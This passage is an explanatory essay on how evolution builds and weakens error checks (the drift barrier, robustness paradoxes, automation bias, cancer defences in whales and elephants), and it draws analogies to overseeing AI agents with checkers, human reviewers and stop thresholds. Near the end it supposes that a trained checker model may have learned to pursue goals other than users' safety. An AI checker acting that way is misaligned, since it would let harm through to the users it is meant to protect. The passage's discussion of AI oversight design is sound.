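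The theory predicts that species with larger populations have lower mutation rates, and they do. On a logarithmic scale, effective population size accounts for 86% of the variation between species in mutations to protein-coding DNA. The researchers estimated population size partly from the mutation rate, so errors could create a false link between the two. They judged the likely errors too small to explain the pattern.

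A competing explanation, that greater accuracy would take too much energy or time, seems weak. Proofreading discards some correct letters, but Lynch and his colleagues point out that copying the whole genome generally takes less than 1% of a cell's energy. Copying speed doesn't seem to limit how fast cells divide, either.

Selection can also shift to other traits before a repair is complete. Venkataram, Monasky and colleagues (*Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection*, 2020) damaged *E. coli*'s protein-building machinery by replacing one essential part with a version from another species or a reconstructed ancestor. In the three worst-affected strains, this cut competitive fitness by 19–35%. The researchers then let ten populations of each strain evolve for 1,000 generations.

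Mutations that improved the protein-building machinery took over early, by generation 300 on average, and then almost stopped, while other parts of the cell continued to improve. Only 3 of the 30 populations became clearly fitter than a control strain that had kept its own version of the part. Further repairs were probably still possible in at least some populations, but they would have helped less than mutations elsewhere in the cell, so bacteria carrying those mutations took over first.

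### Does an extra check make the earlier ones worse?

In *Evolutionary layering and the limits to cellular perfection*, Lynch (2012) argues that even a very successful new mechanism may bring no lasting improvement. The drift barrier applies to the total rate of errors that survive all the checks. If a new check pushes that rate far below the barrier, slight damage to the older checks no longer matters enough for selection to remove it. The damage can then build up until the error rate returns to its earlier level.

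The table gives an invented example in which selection cannot keep the final error rate below one in a million.

| | Errors after the first check | Share missed by the second check | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second check evolves | 1 in 1,000,000 | no second check | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Soon afterwards | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| Much later | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

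The organism ends up with more parts to build and maintain but is no more accurate. It also can't safely lose the second check, because its error rate would then be 100 times higher than before the check evolved.

Some single-celled organisms called ciliates store many of their genes as scrambled pieces and have come to depend on a mechanism that puts the pieces in order before use. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* explains that once such a mechanism exists, the pieces tend to become more scattered, because mutations that scramble them are much more common than mutations that put them back.

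In *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (2007), the American evolutionary biologist Steven Frank describes a related effect that doesn't depend on luck. He argues that protecting a system from the failure of its parts leads to worse parts, because when a fault does less harm, selection favours parts that take fewer resources to make and are less reliable.

His main example is kinetic proofreading, in this case by a receptor that waits before responding to a molecule. Let δ measure how much faster wrong molecules leave than right ones, and τ the length of the wait. Then

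right responses per wrong response = e^(δτ)

if both kinds of molecule arrive equally often. A receptor with δ = 4 and τ = 1 makes about 55 right responses for every wrong one. So does a receptor with δ = 2 and τ = 2, which is half as good at telling the molecules apart but waits twice as long. The longer wait has a price, since the second receptor responds to only 14% of the right molecules that bind to it, compared with 37% for the first. When Frank let both traits evolve in his model, the receptor became less discriminating than it did when he held the wait fixed.

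Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, admits that convincing examples are hard to find in biology, because researchers would have to trace how a protection arose and how the older parts then decayed. The best example he found is in computing, where companies once stored important data on expensive, highly reliable disks. Many now spread partly duplicated data across an array of cheaper disks that fail more often.

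Suppose a good disk has a 1% chance of failing in a year and a cheap one 5%. If two cheap disks hold the same data, fail independently, and an operator replaces a failed disk within a day, the chance of losing the data in a year is about one in 73,000, far lower than with one good disk. But if nobody notices the first failure all year, the chance rises to one in 400. The array makes a failure harmless only while someone can notice it and act on it.

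In this case the whole system improved even though its parts got worse. Frank's theory allows for such a gain, but Lynch expects it to disappear in the long run. Unlike evolution, engineers can decide how reliable the whole system must be and test whether it meets that standard.

### Defects that selection cannot reach

A computer simulation illustrates how a good repair mechanism can stop the underlying parts from improving. In *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model*, Shreesha and Levin (2023) represented an embryo as a row of numbers, one per cell. The closer the numbers were to ascending order, the fitter the embryo. In each generation, the fittest 10% survived, and the program mixed and mutated their rows to make new embryos.

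Some embryos could improve their order before selection by swapping neighbouring cells up to a fixed number of times. Their offspring inherited the row as it was before the swaps. Embryos that couldn't swap took well over 200 generations to reach perfect order. Those allowed 400 swaps took fewer than six generations, but the order they inherited soon stopped improving.

The result follows almost directly from the rules. Once the swaps can put every row in perfect order, a bad row scores as well as a good one, so selection no longer favors good rows. Shreesha and Levin suggest this may explain why planarian flatworms have very disorderly genomes but regrow their bodies reliably. The simulation shows the explanation could work, but it isn't evidence that the worms evolved that way.

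The same problem would arise if developers training an AI model scored its work only after a checker had corrected it. Training would not penalise any error that the checker fixed, and the model could come to depend on the checker. Developers can avoid this by also scoring the uncorrected work. Natural selection cannot do this, because it acts on the finished organism.

### Do people relax when a machine checks for them?

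People often rely too much on automated aids, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch the instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to important events. When it gave no alert, these students missed 41% of the events, although the instruments still showed the events correctly. Students with no computer missed 3%.

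Adding another person may not help. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that pairs made about as many of these errors as people working alone. Both experiments used students, and professionals might have been more careful.

Stronger evidence that skills decay comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients might explain some of the drop. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more growths while they are using AI. Together, these results resemble Frank's disk array, where the whole system improved while its parts got worse.

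The causes differ, though. A person can shift attention away from a task within minutes, and may be right to do so if the aid rarely fails and other work needs doing. Evolution takes many generations to weaken an old check, and no organism decides to rely on the new one.

People can also recover their attention, and airports help screeners maintain it by using software that inserts images of fake weapons into some X-ray scans of luggage. The software then tells the screener whether they caught the fake. Screeners therefore see apparent threats more often, and the airport can measure their miss rate. An AI developer could likewise plant known errors in the work that human reviewers see, to measure the reviewers' miss rate before a real error gets through.

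### Where evolution built stronger checks

Extra checks don't seem to always decay. If they did, large animals should have very high rates of cancer. An adult bowhead whale can weigh more than 80 tonnes, over a thousand times as much as a person, and can live for more than 200 years, so it has far more cells that could turn cancerous and more time for that to happen. Yet large, long-lived species do not generally get more cancer than small ones, a pattern biologists call Peto's paradox.

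Elephants seem to rely partly on killing damaged cells. In 2015, two research groups reported that African elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, the gene for the protein p53, while people have one. Elephant blood cells were about twice as likely as human ones to self-destruct after radiation exposure. Most of the extra copies are incomplete, and it isn't clear how many contribute.

In *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale*, Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues (2025) expected to find extra barriers to cancer in whales too. They took connective-tissue cells from whales and people and added a gene that lets cells keep dividing. The human cells needed three more cancer-promoting genes to become cancerous, but the whale cells needed only two. The whale cells were also no more likely than the human cells to die after DNA damage.

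The whale cells were better at avoiding mutations in the first place. They repaired broken DNA more often and more accurately, and their mismatch repair was more efficient than that of human, cow or mouse cells. The researchers traced part of the difference to the protein CIRBP, which whale cells make in large amounts. Putting the whale's version of the CIRBP gene into human cells doubled their rate of DNA repair, according to The New York Times (2025). Fruit flies with extra CIRBP lived longer.

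These experiments used one type of cell, and most human cancers begin in another, so the whale's other tissues may differ. But the results show that evolution can produce more accurate repair than humans have. They may also fit Frank's theory, because excellent repair would reduce the need for later barriers to cancer. Nobody knows whether whales lost such barriers after their repair improved or never had them.

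The drift barrier blocks improvements with small benefits, but a check that stops a whale from dying of cancer before it can breed has a large one. The barrier therefore doesn't rule out stronger checks in large animals, even though their populations are small. Evolution also seems to leave weaker protection where the danger is smaller. *Trade-off between reducing mutational accumulation and increasing commitment to differentiation* reports that, after adjusting for size, small tissues whose cells divide slowly are less well protected against cancer than large tissues whose cells divide quickly.

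Evolution is a poor guide to how much checking an AI system needs, because the strength of a biological check reflects how much past errors reduced the number of surviving offspring. Most human cancers appear after the usual age for having children, when selection against them is weak, but people still want to avoid them. An AI developer may also need to prevent a kind of harm that has never happened and so has never been selected against.

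### Cells are replaceable, but some actions are final

Elephants can kill cells that might be faulty with little harm because they can usually replace them. Ron Sender and Ron Milo estimated in 2021 that a human body replaces about 330 billion cells a day, so losing a few healthy ones to a false alarm hardly matters.

If F is the cost of a false alarm, H the cost of missing a real danger, and p the probability that the danger is real, stopping is worthwhile when

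p > F / (F + H)

If stopping an AI agent wastes a minute and the harm would take a week to repair, it makes sense to stop the agent whenever the chance of harm is above about one in 10,000, even if most stops turn out to be false alarms.

Bodies cannot always replace the cells they destroy, such as the insulin-making cells lost in type 1 diabetes. Firsanov and colleagues also point out that killing more damaged cells is unlikely to slow ageing, so the bowhead whale may benefit from relying on repair instead.

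An AI agent's drafts, and its work on an isolated copy of a project, are as disposable as skin cells, but a later check can do little about a payment or an email to a customer. Correcting errors late, as biology often does, is therefore safe only for actions that someone can undo. Engineers can make more actions reversible, for instance by holding payments for an hour or moving deleted files to a temporary folder, which gives a second check time to work.

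Replacing a faulty AI agent also does less than replacing a faulty cell. A new skin cell normally comes from a stem cell that lacks the old cell's mutation. Restarting an agent clears its working memory, including any malicious instructions it has picked up, but the restarted agent runs on the same model and so keeps any fault in that model.

### Checkers with a stake in the result

A body's cells descend from one fertilised egg, so they have the same genes apart from the mutations they acquire. In most animals, the cells that will become eggs or sperm separate from the rest early in development. A T cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, so its genes are passed on only if the body survives and reproduces. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* lists the single-cell start and the early separation of reproductive cells among the mechanisms that limit conflict between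 cells.

A mutated cell can multiply at the body's expense, even though it will usually die with the body. *The evolution of barriers to exploitation* describes cancer as a conflict between a cell's short-term reproduction and the survival of the whole organism. The immune system's own cells can turn cancerous, as they do in lymphoma, so sharing an origin with the body's other cells doesn't guarantee that a checker will keep protecting the body.

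An AI checker has no such stake in its users' welfare. It loses nothing if it lets through an action that empties someone's bank account. This hardly matters for a simple program. Lean's kernel has no stake in mathematics, yet it checks proofs very reliably because it has no goals that could conflict with the job. The lack of a stake is more worrying in a trained model that can reason about its situation and may have learned to pursue something other than its users' safety. Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to build a capable checker without such goals.

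In a body, the cells that do the checking are related both to the cells they check and to everything they protect. When a developer uses the same model family for an agent and its checker, those two are each other's closest relatives in the system, but that relationship gives the checker no stake in what happens to the user.

An AI checker's stake in preventing harm has to come from the people who run it. A company can lose customers or face a lawsuit if its checker lets through serious harm. But it can also lose customers if the checker blocks too much, and it may not have to pay for harm to people who never used its product. The company's interests are therefore tied much less closely to those of the people at risk than a T cell's survival is to the body's.
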